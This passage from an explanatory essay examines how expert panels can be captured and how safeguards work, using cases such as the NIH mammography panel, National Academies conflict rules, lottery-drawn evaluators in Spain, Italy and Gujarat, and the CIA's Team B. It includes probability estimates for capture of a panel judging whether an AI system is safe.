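Meanwhile, the Senate unanimously passed a resolution urging the institute to return to its old guidelines, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute. The resolution had no legal force, but Congress controls the institute's budget. In the Congressional Record, one senator said that he respected the panel's conclusions but believed its message to women was wrong. He said his wife and mother had both survived breast cancer because doctors had found it early. The panel had already explained that cases like theirs cannot settle the matter, because screening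 tends to pick up slow-growing cancers, which women are more likely to survive no matter when doctors find them.

Klausner asked the advisory board, which had opposed the institute's change of policy in 1993, to take up the issue. The institute then went back to recommending regular mammograms for women in their forties.

Nobody captured the panel in the sense used here, since its majority published the conclusion it had reached. NIH had always said that its panels' statements were not government policy, so the institute was entitled to disagree, and Klausner had a scientific case for doing so. But the institute could reject the finding without showing that the panel had made a mistake. It could put the question to a second body, whose earlier position was on record, and follow that body's advice. Using a neutral panel can protect the findings from pressure without ensuring that the government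 follows them. If the government had been legally bound to act on the finding, the senators would have had to put pressure on the panel's members before they voted, or on the people who chose them.

The trials did not settle who was right, either. Major medical organisations still disagreed afterwards. In Cancer Network's *Key Organizations Offer No Consensus on Mammography*, Mary Costanza, a professor of medicine, attributed this partly to conflicting studies and partly to the organisations' use of "different rules of evidence".

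### Who briefs the jury

In the NIH programme, a planning committee drafted the questions and the agenda, and nominated both the speakers and the panel. Its chair usually came from the institute sponsoring the conference. Apart from the panel's chair, committee members could not sit on the panel, but they could speak at the conference. A researcher could therefore help write the questions and then appear before the panel as an expert on them. NIH asked the committee's outside members to disclose their interests but did not require them to be neutral.

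A sponsor that wanted a particular verdict could have used these powers without appointing any biased panellists. Had the mammography questions covered only the benefits, the same 12 people, with the same eight trials, could have reported a 16% reduction in deaths and said nothing about false alarms. The sponsoring institute's director opposed the verdict, so the institute's part in the planning evidently did not guarantee the result he favoured.

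NIH had some protection against a skewed selection of speakers. It required the programme to include divergent views, and in later years the panel received a literature review from an independent research centre before it heard any speakers. Such protection matters more for a neutral jury than for a panel of specialists, because specialists already know the studies that a speaker leaves out, while a jury has only two or three days to find out what is missing.

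The programme closed in 2013. NIH's *Consensus Development Program* attributes the closure to the growth of other organisations that review evidence, and credits the programme with more than 160 statements. It lists the National Academies among the programme's successors.

### What should a panel balance?

The Academies avoid some of these problems because their members know the field, but somebody has to decide which views belong on the committee. In 2006, the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer advocacy group, examined a sample of Academies panels. McCook's *Conflicts of interest at Federal agencies* reports that nearly one in five of the scientists had direct financial ties to companies with a stake in the outcome. CSPI judged nearly half of the panels imbalanced because they had too many members with industry ties and too few with offsetting ties, such as to environmental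 groups. Merrill Goozner of CSPI acknowledged that the Academies consistently produced "pretty good reports", but expected any influence to show up in finer questions, such as how much dioxin is toxic.

The Academies have tightened their rules in response to such criticism, though not quickly. A 2016 review found that six of the 20 members of their committee on genetically engineered crops had financial conflicts that the committee's report did not disclose, according to BioEdge's *National Academies respond to conflict of interest claims*. The finding was awkward because the Academies' endorsement had helped move the debate over these crops away from safety. The Academies announced a policy revision the following year (Taylor, *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*) and adopted the present rules in 2021. These rules allow someone who stopped consulting for a company the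 previous year to serve after disclosing the work. POGO (2021), a watchdog group, said that the new policy still fell short of keeping people with problematic interests off committees.

CSPI and the Academies also differ over what a panel should balance. CSPI counted members' affiliations and weighed industry against public interest groups. The Academies' policy refers to a range of perspectives, which leaves more to judgement. US law requires federal advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" but does not define the term. Frederick Anderson, a lawyer who had served on Academies panels for 30 years, argued in *Improving Scientific Advice to Government* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) that organisers should balance disciplines and ignore interest groups. He worried that the search for neutral or offsetting members was keeping the best scientists off panels, though he admitted that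 he had only impressions, not data.

Balancing a panel by discipline is not entirely neutral, since RAND's results suggest that a doctor's specialty partly predicts their verdict. The same problem arose when the Academies announced a committee on the need for monkeys and other primates in medical research. Ten of the 13 members had used animals in their own work, according to the Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies' Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria*. The institute campaigns against such research, so it is hardly neutral itself. But its count raises a real difficulty, because the ten are both the people who know most about the subject and one side of the argument.

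Giving each side equal seats can also make a fringe view look like half of the field, a problem known as false balance. Suppose that 95% of researchers accept a finding and 5% reject it. A 12-member panel split evenly between the two camps would give the dissenters six seats, ten times their share of the field. If the panel needs a three-quarters majority, any four members can block the verdict, so the dissenters could block it on their own. An interested party could bring this about by convincing the appointing authority that there were two sides, without changing any researcher's mind.

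Seating people in proportion to their numbers avoids this but has other weaknesses. In the example, the dissenters would be due 0.6 of a seat, so the organisers would have to choose between giving them one seat and none. Giving them none is a risk because a small minority is occasionally right. Funding can also affect how many people hold each view. If one industry pays for most of the research in a field, proportional seating will carry its influence into the panel.

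A lone dissenter may not achieve much. *The social and cultural construction of psychiatric knowledge* describes how a critic of the diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) was treated when Britain was preparing its national ADHD guideline. Before agreeing to speak at an expert meeting, he told the organisers he feared being the "token" critic, and they reassured him. He says the guideline group then asked him nothing about the substance of his argument. He co-wrote the paper, so this is one side's version, but an organiser who wanted to appear balanced could easily do the same. A dissenter with a seat on an Academies committee has more leverage, because the Academies place a high value on a report without dissent and colleagues will bargain over wording to get one.

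The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, leaves judgements about bias to the national academies that nominate its panel members. Under its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* (2026), panel members sign a statement about conflicts of interest but not about bias, which the network considers "too subjective". The US Academies do judge bias, and may turn away anyone who is not open to changing their mind. This can keep out people with unfounded views, but also well-informed critics who have good reasons for holding firm. Because the Academies discuss a committee's composition in private, outsiders have little chance of telling the two cases apart.

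## Choosing evaluators by lot: academic panels in Spain and Italy, auditors in Gujarat

Selection by lot takes the choice of members away from the appointing authority. Anyone who watches the draw can confirm that nobody picked the members, but outsiders cannot check this when the National Academies choose a committee's members in private.

Drawing evaluators by lot doesn't change who is eligible. If 30% of the eligible people work for one company, its staff will hold 30% of the seats on average, and more on some panels. A party that wants to control the verdict can no longer choose the members, but it can still try to get its own people into the pool.

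Spain and Italy have both used lotteries to choose the professors who decide other academics' promotions, and the Indian state of Gujarat tried one for pollution auditors. Promotion committees judge people rather than technical questions, so they are not quite expert consensus bodies. But researchers can find out which evaluators already knew which candidates, and the random draw lets them test how those ties affect the committees' decisions.

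### Spain's national exams

In the 1990s, Spanish universities gave 93% of their tenured posts to internal candidates. To give merit more weight, the government required anyone seeking a post as an associate or full professor at a public university from 2002 to 2006 to first pass a national exam in their discipline. *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2012) describes the process. Once the list of candidates had closed, ministry officials put one ball for each eligible evaluator into a drum and drew a committee of seven, plus seven reserves in case anyone resigned. Evaluators needed a minimum research record, which about 80% of full professors and 70% of associate professors had. There were roughly ten candidates for every post, and the committee decided by majority vote.

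Suppose two candidates each have a former PhD supervisor among the eligible evaluators. Before the draw, they have the same chance of having their supervisor on the committee. If the draw then selects only one of the supervisors, the difference between the candidates' positions is due to chance. Zinovyeva and Bagues made this comparison across 967 exams and more than 31,000 applications. For each candidate, they subtracted the expected number of connections on the committee from the actual number after the draw.

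About 11% of candidates passed. An extra connection on the committee changed their chances as follows:

| Evaluator's tie to the candidate | Change in chance of passing | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| PhD supervisor or co-author | +9 percentage points | +78% |
| Colleague from the same university | +4 points | +35% |
| Weak tie, such as having sat on the candidate's thesis committee | +2 points | +19% |
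| Indirect tie, such as a shared co-author | No detectable effect | – |

Having a supervisor or co-author on the committee helped about as much as being one standard deviation above the other candidates in publications, citations, doctoral students and thesis committees all at once. These figures come from a working paper. *Does random selection of commissioners improve the quality of selected candidates* (Checchi, De Poli and Rettore, 2017) gives the published estimate for strong ties as 50%, which is lower but still large.

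Zinovyeva and Bagues tested whether evaluators favour people they know, as when a supervisor votes for a former student, because they are better informed about those candidates' ability. They looked at what the successful candidates did over the next five years. Those who had passed with a supervisor, co-author or colleague on the committee had weaker research records than the other successful candidates, both before the exam and afterwards. Those who had passed with a weak tie on the committee went on to do better than the others. This second result is only marginally significant overall, but it is clear for associate professors. They have had less time to build a public record, so an acquaintance may know more about them than a stranger does.

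*The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2015) also concludes that bias outweighs better information when the evaluator is the candidate's supervisor, colleague or co-author. Zinovyeva and Bagues accept that close colleagues may know about qualities that a publication record misses, such as a candidate's generosity with their time, but doubt that this could explain so large an advantage.

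Close ties do not always lead to worse choices. *Promotion through Connections* (2017), which reanalyses the Spanish data, refers to earlier research on leading economics and finance journals, where articles by authors with ties to the editor tend to attract more citations. Incentives may explain the contrast with Spain. An editor who publishes a friend's weak paper harms her own journal, but when a Spanish evaluator promoted a weak candidate, the candidate usually went to work elsewhere or returned to a department that wanted him.

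Spain also required evaluators to step aside if they had a very close personal connection with a candidate, but of the 832 professors drawn to judge their own former PhD students, only 22 resigned. The lottery prevented anyone from choosing a friendly committee, but friendly evaluators could still be drawn by chance. Zinovyeva and Bagues write that it introduced "an element of randomness relative to who benefits from connections". The lottery also favoured candidates from large departments, who had more colleagues in the draw.

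These results support combining a lottery with an enforced rule that excludes evaluators with close ties to the candidate, rather than relying on them to recuse themselves. They also count against excluding everyone who has met the candidate, because evaluators who knew the candidate slightly brought useful knowledge that strangers would have lacked.

### Italy's half-lottery

Italy's system allowed more discretion. Before 2008, a university department with a vacancy appointed one member of a five-person committee, and professors in the field elected the other four. The committee could declare two candidates qualified, and the department then hired one of them. This made the result easy to fix in advance, because the department's member could invite colleagues from elsewhere to join the committee and promise that the second qualification would go to a candidate those colleagues favoured.

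In 2008, the government told each field to elect 12 professors instead, and the ministry would draw four of them by lot. The department still appointed the fifth member. Checchi and colleagues compared 664 competitions at four large universities before and after the change. The table shows how many percentage points each tie added to a candidate's chance of qualifying as an associate professor.

| Tie | Fields | Before | After |
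|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four outside evaluators came from the candidate's university | Sciences, medicine and engineering | 19 | 4 |
| Same | Humanities, law and social sciences | 29 | 19 |
| Candidate already worked in the department with the vacancy | Sciences, medicine and engineering | 35 | Slightly less |
| Same | Humanities, law and social sciences | 40 | Slightly less |

Choosing the outside evaluators by lot weakened candidates' ties to them but barely affected the advantage of working in the hiring department. About half of the qualified candidates were insiders both before and after the reform. The most likely reason is that the department still chose one panel member itself and still decided whom to hire. This evidence is weaker than Spain's because comparing two periods can pick up the effects of other simultaneous changes, and the sample covers only about 11% of Italy's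 competitions.

Reducing the influence of connections did not make merit count for more. The published version of *Does Random Selection of Selectors Improve the Quality of Selected Candidates* (Checchi, De Poli and Rettore, 2018) reports that a candidate's scientific quality had a minimal effect on the result both before and after the reform. A lottery can stop two departments from trading favours, but it gives evaluators no new reason to read the candidates' publications carefully.

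The number of applicants per competition also roughly doubled, because outsiders now had some hope of winning. Candidates could compete at most five times a year, but some apparently applied more often and then withdrew from the competitions whose committees they liked least.

Italy moved to a national qualification in 2010, again with randomly drawn evaluators. Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2015), in *Connections in Scientific Committees and Applicants' Self-Selection*, studied 300,000 individual evaluation reports from this system. When the draw put a colleague, co-author or supervisor on the committee, researchers with weak records became less likely to apply, presumably because their contact had warned them that they would fail. Those who did apply received more positive reports from the evaluators they knew. In the later version, Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2019) calculate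 that ignoring these decisions about whether to apply would overstate the advantage of a connection by 29%.

The timing of the draw therefore matters. Spain closed the list of candidates before drawing the committee, so nobody could wait to see who was on it before deciding whether to apply. If a company could withdraw its application after seeing the panel, it could reapply until it drew a panel it liked.

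### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Gujarat used a lottery to assign evaluators who worked alone. Since 1996, the state has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Originally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. The written rules looked strict, since an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for filing an inaccurate report.

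In practice, plants shopped around for lenient auditors. Plants that reported a payment had spent an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on their audits, well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a treatment with four parts:

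1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges that never audited this class of plant repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

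Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of the plants that had kept the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants just under the limit, at between 75% and 100% of what the law allowed, but the colleges found 19% in that range.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The treatment cut that rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at the treatment plants than at the others, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms. Some false reporting continued. At the treatment plants, auditors still put 39% of the particle readings just under the limit,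 compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

About six months after the last audits, emissions were also lower in the treatment group than in the control group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator usually kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so an honest report posed little risk to a plant slightly over the limit. A few very high readings in the control group account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme values.

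None of these effects can be credited to the random assignment of auditors alone, because plants in the treatment group received all of the changes as a package and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence on the other parts of the package, but none that isolates the lottery. Reported pollution at plants in the treatment group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, though the researchers had not randomised that change separately. Auditors under the old system also reported more accurately after one of their plants had received a surprise check.

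The parts of the reform probably depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, or skip the sampling if the fee did not cover it. Surprise checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, because plants would still choose whom to hire next year. The lottery removes that reason, because a reputation for leniency no longer brings in work.

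The accuracy bonus also depended on being able to repeat the auditor's measurement. In Gujarat, another team could take a second pollution reading about ten days after the first. A second team could perhaps rerun an AI auditor's tests in the same way. But no repeat measurement can check a panel's overall judgement that a system is safe, so random assignment and independent pay would have to work for such panels without the bonus.

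### How many captured members a draw will seat

Suppose that a panel of 15 decides whether an AI system is safe, and that 12 members must vote yes. A party with a stake in the answer controls 30% of the pool. If *X* is the number of its people on the panel, the chance that it gets at least *k* seats is

P(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σ C(15, *i*) × 0.3ⁱ × 0.7¹⁵⁻ⁱ, adding up the terms from *i* = *k* to *i* = 15.

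C(15, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* members from 15. For exactly four captured members, it is 1,365, so the term is 1,365 × 0.0081 × 0.0198, or about 22%. Adding the terms for five through 15 gives a 70% chance of four or more captured members.

This binomial approximation treats every seat as a separate draw with the same 30% chance, which is nearly right when the pool is much larger than the panel. It also assumes that everyone drawn agrees to serve, that the captured members vote together, and that no one else votes with them. The table shows what captured members could then do alone under different voting rules.

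| Votes needed for "safe" | Chance that captured members can declare "safe" alone | Blocking minority | Chance that captured members can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 8 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 6 | 28% |
| 12 | 0.009% | 4 | 70% |
| 15 | Almost 0 | 1 | 99.5% |

With a 12-vote rule, a developer that had captured 30% of the pool could force through a "safe" verdict in fewer than 1 in 10,000 draws. An opponent with the same share could block that verdict in about 70% of draws. A lottery combined with a high threshold therefore protects much better against forcing through a "safe" verdict than against blocking one.

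In practice, some honest members will also vote the way the captors want. Suppose each uncaptured member independently has a certain chance of voting "safe". The next table compares the chance of a "safe" verdict from a clean pool with the chance when one side has captured 30% of the pool.

| Chance that an honest member votes "safe" | Who has captured 30% | Under a 12-vote rule | Under a 10-vote rule |
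|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Opponents | Falls from 94% to 14% | Falls from 99.8% to 50% |
| 50% | Developer | Rises from 2% to 17% | Rises from 15% to 56% |
| 10% | Developer | Rises from almost 0 to 0.1% | Rises from almost 0 to 2% |

Lowering the threshold to ten votes makes obstruction harder, but it gives a developer better than even odds of a "safe" verdict whenever honest experts are split. If a premature "safe" would be much worse than a long delay, the 12-vote rule is the better choice, and its drafters should expect deadlock. Letting a second, freshly drawn panel hear a case that the first one blocked could reduce the deadlock. The chance that captured members could block both panels on their own is 0.7 × 0.7, or about 49%. But each new hearing gives a developer another chance of a lucky draw, so the law would have to limit the number of attempts, as Italy did.

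Reducing the captured share of the pool helps against both a developer and an opponent. If the share is 20%, captured members could block a 12-vote verdict alone in 35% of draws, and if it is 10%, in fewer than 6%. With the share at 30%, no voting rule in the first table does as well against both sides at once.

### Small pools, uneven competence and packed lists

A specialised field may have too few people for a lottery to make much difference. In Spain's smaller disciplines, candidates could expect to have more contacts on the committee, and a supervisor or co-author who was drawn helped them more than in larger disciplines. In Italy, 74 of the 371 official research fields had 13 or fewer full professors, so all the full professors in those fields went into the pool without an election.

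A small pool does not make the draw much riskier. If officials draw 15 members from a pool of 40 that contains 12 captured people, the captured members win a majority in just under 2% of draws, less often than in a large pool with the same share of captured people. They win at least four seats in 76% of draws, slightly more often than in the large pool. But in a small field nearly everyone has worked with everyone else, so a strict rule on close ties may leave nobody to draw. Zinovyeva and Bagues recommend defining disciplines broadly enough for conflict rules to work. Italy did something similar by adding professors from related fields when the candidate's own field had too few. With a broader pool, some members will know less about the subject.

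Checchi and colleagues raise a different objection, that chance is as likely to pick a bad evaluator as a good one. Under the old Italian rules, a strong department could put together a distinguished committee and so attract strong candidates. A draw stops departments from assembling the best committees as well as the worst. Italy's later national system responds with a minimum standard, requiring evaluators to come from the top half of their field by published work and citations. That is workable in medicine or physics, where researchers broadly accept such measures, but Checchi and colleagues consider any threshold rather arbitrary in fields where researchers do not. A minimum standard also would not make panels interchangeable, since RAND's panels of nominated experts still disagreed about many cases.

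The most serious objection is that a lottery leads interested parties to try to capture the pool instead of the panel. If a developer has captured 60 people in a pool of 200 and gets 34 more of its people added to the list, its share rises from 30% to 40%. Its chance of a majority on a panel of 15 then rises from 5% to 21%, and its chance of at least four seats from 70% to 91%. It might do this by encouraging its allies to sign up. In 2006 Spain replaced its lottery drum with a system that chose evaluators from professors who volunteered, and volunteers are likely to include the people who care most about the result.

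Published eligibility rules make this kind of packing harder. If everyone who meets a stated standard enters the pool automatically, as in Spain's original system, an interested party has to create new experts instead of recruiting willing ones. Officials can also publish the list and close it before anyone knows which case the panel will hear. But someone still has to write the standard. An appointing authority that wanted a friendly panel could require, say, five years' experience building large AI systems, then hold an honest draw from a pool made up largely of company staff.

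A stratified draw, which divides the pool into groups and draws a fixed number of members from each, limits how many seats any one group can win. Spain drew full and associate professors separately for its associate exams, and allowed no more than one researcher from the national research council on a committee. But stratifying can also make it easier for a captor to block a verdict. Suppose the pool for the panel of 15 has three equal groups with five seats each, and the captor controls 90% of one group and nobody in the other two, so 30% of the whole pool. The captor can never win a majority, but its chance of holding the four seats it needs to block a 12-vote verdict rises from 70% in an unstratified draw to 92%. Giving that group three seats instead of five would remove its power to block alone. However, someone would have to decide which group deserved fewer seats, which would give the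 appointing authority back some of the discretion that the lottery had removed.

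## Competitive review: the CIA's Team B exercise of 1976

Exclusion, balance and selection by lot are all meant to put suitable people on a panel. Competitive review adds a second team in case a suitable panel is still wrong. In 1976, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) opened its secret forecasts of Soviet nuclear strength to three teams of outsiders, known as Team B. One team studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another Soviet air defences, and the third what Soviet leaders intended to do with their weapons. A Senate committee later praised the work on missiles and air defences, but concluded that the choice of members for the third team had predetermined its findings about Soviet intentions.

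### Forecasts that had gone wrong

American intelligence agencies pool their judgement in documents called National Intelligence Estimates. In the 1970s, one estimate each year covered Soviet forces for a nuclear war with the United States. An agency that disagreed with the main text could add a dissent. Senator Gary Hart later pointed out that the annual estimate could affect tens of billions of dollars in defence spending and the prospects for arms control.

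*Breaking the ONE* (Pulcini, 2022) traces dissatisfaction with the estimates to the 1960s. Policymakers complained that the office in charge of them pushed the agencies towards a single agreed view and left out the alternatives. William Colby, who became the CIA's director in 1973, abolished the office and gave its work to individual officers who reported to him, but the complaints continued.

The critics had good evidence. Much of the argument was about intercontinental missiles, which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history published by the CIA, compares the agencies' forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

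| Year of estimate | Launchers expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The 1957 forecast came just after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and it fed American fears of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. Satellite photographs ended those fears in 1961. From 1963, the analysts forecast the next year or two accurately but underestimated growth after that, because they assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. The Soviet Union kept building until it had passed the American total of 1,054.

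The 1964 forecast is the best argument for bringing in outsiders, because it shows that letting agencies dissent does not help much when they all share the same mistaken assumption. The real number was almost twice the top of the forecast range, and no agency had come close. Even the air force, which usually gave the highest figures, dissented in favour of only 600 to 900.

### The Board gets its review

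The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board was a group of prominent outsiders, including the physicist Edward Teller, who reviewed the agencies' work for the president. On 8 August 1975 its chairman, the retired admiral George W. Anderson Jr., gave President Gerald Ford a letter in which he called the previous year's estimate "seriously misleading" and complacent (Anderson, 1975, *Letter to Mr. President from George W. Anderson Jr. Admiral USN (Ret.)*).

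Anderson disputed three technical judgements. The analysts had averaged the best and worst cases for Soviet missile accuracy, although the data could support either. He estimated that the more alarming reading would multiply the explosive effect on a target almost tenfold. He also thought the agencies were too confident both that American missile submarines would remain safe until 1985 and that low-flying American bombers could get past Soviet air defences.

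His main remedy was to have separate teams write competing analyses of the most important questions. He also suggested that the agencies write their best cases for and against the view that the country faced a serious problem. The exercise that followed included an outside case for alarm but no matching case for reassurance.

Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, agreed to the Board's request in September 1975. Colby, backed by all the agency heads, persuaded Ford that it was too late to bring outsiders into an estimate already under way, and proposed that the Board look at the finished document first. The officials who briefed the Board that December planned to report that their judgements had "not changed markedly" in a year, according to *Briefing Notes Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Conflict Through the Mid 1980s* (1975). Three Board members, Teller, John Foster and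 Robert Galvin, examined the new estimate and found it weak, and the Board repeated its request in April 1976.

By then George Bush had replaced Colby, and Ford faced a challenge from hard-liners in his own party. Pulcini writes that Ford gave in and instructed Bush to go ahead. *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1978) instead describes Bush as consenting to a request from the Board.

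The CIA helped set the terms. According to the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, a CIA official named Carver drafted the letter setting out the Board's ground rules, then asked Bush for permission to send it. "Let her fly!! OK," Bush wrote on the note. That same month, May 1976, the press reported that the CIA had doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending. The CIA had not changed its count of Soviet weapons, but the news probably made it harder for the agency to resist a review.

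### Three teams

Bush's representatives arranged the exercise, and members of the Board actively helped choose the outsiders. Powerbase's *Team B*, a wiki page, lists Roland Herbst as leader of the missile-accuracy team and Charles Lerch as leader of the air-defence team. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the team on Soviet objectives. Its members and advisers included several well-known critics of the arms control talks with Moscow, such as the veteran official Paul Nitze. General Daniel Graham, another member, had already condemned the estimates he was reviewing and had formally asked the government to fix them while he was head of the Defense Intelligence Agency.

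The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) contains the minutes of the objectives team's first meeting, on 18 August 1976. Pipes remarked that nobody had fixed the team's mandate, "and perhaps that's just as well". The members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief" and agreed that the existing estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, including the assumption that the Soviet military effort was basically defensive. Their library of documents would not be complete until the following Monday. This does not prove that they ignored the evidence, since members such as Graham already knew the estimates well, but they had clearly chosen a side before they started work.

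A week later, Pipes set out two tasks for the team. It would see whether the data could support a different estimate of the Soviet threat and, if so, argue for that estimate as strongly as possible. It would also criticise the methods behind the official estimates.

The agencies and the outsiders wrote their drafts with little contact, then debated them at three formal meetings. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that the discussions of missiles and air defences involved real give-and-take, while the discussion of Soviet objectives was more heated and settled less. Garthoff goes further, saying that the process ended without a full confrontation between the opposing views.

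In the objectives team's report, *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (CIA, December 1976), Pipes and his colleagues concluded that within ten years Soviet leaders might well expect enough military superiority to pursue their aims far more aggressively, even by challenging the West directly.

The report was secret, but Pipes wanted as many people as possible to read it. On 2 December, after a CIA memorandum had ruled out declassification, he told his team that he would appeal to the Board. He also suggested that members could publish articles without the classified material. Wolfowitz, one of the team's advisers, feared that selective leaks would distort the report and discredit the team.

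Details leaked several times, against the express instructions of Bush and the Board's new chairman, Leo Cherne. The best-known account appeared in the New York Times on 26 December. The Senate committee rejected as false one press claim that Team B had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees". Investigators never established who had talked to the press.

### How the review failed, step by step

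The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in February 1978. It approved of having outsiders review the estimates and found that Team B had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. But it said the composition of the objectives team meant that "the outcome of the exercise was predetermined". The committee chose not to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. It identified failures in the task, the selection of members, the debate and the supervision.

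The selection failed because the Board had complained that the estimates were too low and then helped choose the people who would check them. The committee found that the objectives team represented only one segment of expert opinion. According to the team's minutes, its timetable allowed for sending the draft to Teller and Foster for criticism. Both had sat on the three-man committee that called for the exercise, and because they already agreed with the team, they were unlikely to find the weakest points in its draft.

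Bush and the Board had agreed that the outsiders would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate, but the objectives team spent much of its effort attacking much older estimates. It had drifted from competitive review towards the work of a red team, which only has to find faults. Old estimates are easier to criticise because their errors have become clear, and the critic does not have to make a forecast that might also prove wrong.

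The committee blamed the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate "prestigious and articulate" opponents. The two-team format also made the agencies look uniformly dovish, though their views varied widely. In the 1976 estimate, the air force warned that the Soviet Union was driving for superiority, while the State Department's analysts doubted that Soviet leaders expected to gain much from their new weapons.

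Finally, the committee found that supervision of the objectives team was "fairly loose". The minutes suggest that this was partly because the person who let the team widen its task came from the Board that had wanted the review. In early September, Pipes took his two tasks to Galvin, who led the Board's work on the exercise. Galvin approved both and said the team could also recommend changes to the estimates and consider whether domestic politics had influenced them.

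Team B had little direct effect on the official estimates. Garthoff thinks it encouraged the more alarmed military agencies and made the CIA more guarded about Soviet aims, but he attributes the later changes in the weapons forecasts to new evidence. President Jimmy Carter abolished the Board in 1977. The committee still wanted outside reviews to continue, with broadly representative teams and stricter monitoring.

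### Should a challenger be balanced?

Senators Gary Hart, Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Malcolm Wallop attached their own views to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence report. Moynihan and Wallop defended Team B, and their case is stronger than the "predetermined" verdict suggests.

Moynihan, a Democrat, saw nothing wrong with a one-sided review team. The exercise was meant to find out why the estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with the estimators. If a similar team had reviewed the missile gap in 1962, he wrote, it might have consisted of analysts who had doubted the gap existed. He thought government committees tended to seek consensus and become comfortable with their own arguments, and that a pointed challenge would make them face the difficulties. A broadly representative team could easily reach the same sort of compromise as the original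 estimators.

He also warned that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call the panel biased. He proposed judging each side by how well it had predicted and explained recent events, and he thought the official estimates of the previous dozen years had mostly failed that test. Meanwhile, Team B's view of Soviet ambitions had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy" in Washington.

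Wallop, a Republican, attacked the committee's decision to examine only procedure. He argued that an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy, so nobody can say which analysis was better without deciding which was true. In his account, the agencies had first predicted that the Soviet Union would not try to match the American missile force, then that it would not greatly exceed that force, and then that it would not seek decisive superiority. He said that analysts who disagreed had been confined to "little footnotes".

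He blamed a habit of judging Soviet forces by American ideas. The agencies' measures reflected the doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself, but Soviet military writers treated nuclear war as winnable. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), from an American defence policy institute, still credits Team B with exposing this "mirror-imaging". Even Garthoff, a severe critic of Team B, accepts that the agencies did it. For example, they were slow to see why Moscow wanted so many weapons aimed at Europe and Asia, because American planners considered those regions peripheral.

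Wallop's wider point applies to any expert consensus body. Experts become attached to positions they have defended for years, and they may hedge a joint report so carefully that some paragraph will fit any outcome. He wanted separate teams, each making the best case it could from the evidence.

Hart, a Democrat, thought the exercise was "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He noted that the agencies could already dissent and that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than either the CIA or the State Department. He thought that choosing outsiders for their known opinions and telling them to argue a position had intimidated analysts with more balanced views. He saw some value in a worst-case analysis but believed the president also needed to know what was likely to happen.

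Hart was in effect alleging that the safeguard had been used as a means of capture. The evidence for this is mixed. The Board did help pick people who shared its complaint, but their strong opinions were a bias, not a financial conflict of interest, and the official estimate changed little.

Moynihan is right that a challenger can be useful without being balanced, but its conclusion then tells the reader much less. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that the Soviet threat is worse than the estimate suggests. A neutral panel would report danger 80% of the time if the threat really were worse, and 20% of the time if it were not. If the panel reports danger, the official should raise the 30% to

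(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%.

A team that would report danger whatever the facts does so 100% of the time in both cases, so the same calculation leaves the official's estimate at 30%. The team's verdict is therefore uninformative, though its arguments may still be useful if someone competent checks them. This is also why leaks are especially damaging to this kind of review. Newspaper readers learned that a group of distinguished outsiders was alarmed, but the heart of the report never reached the press, as Moynihan himself complained.

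### Who was right?

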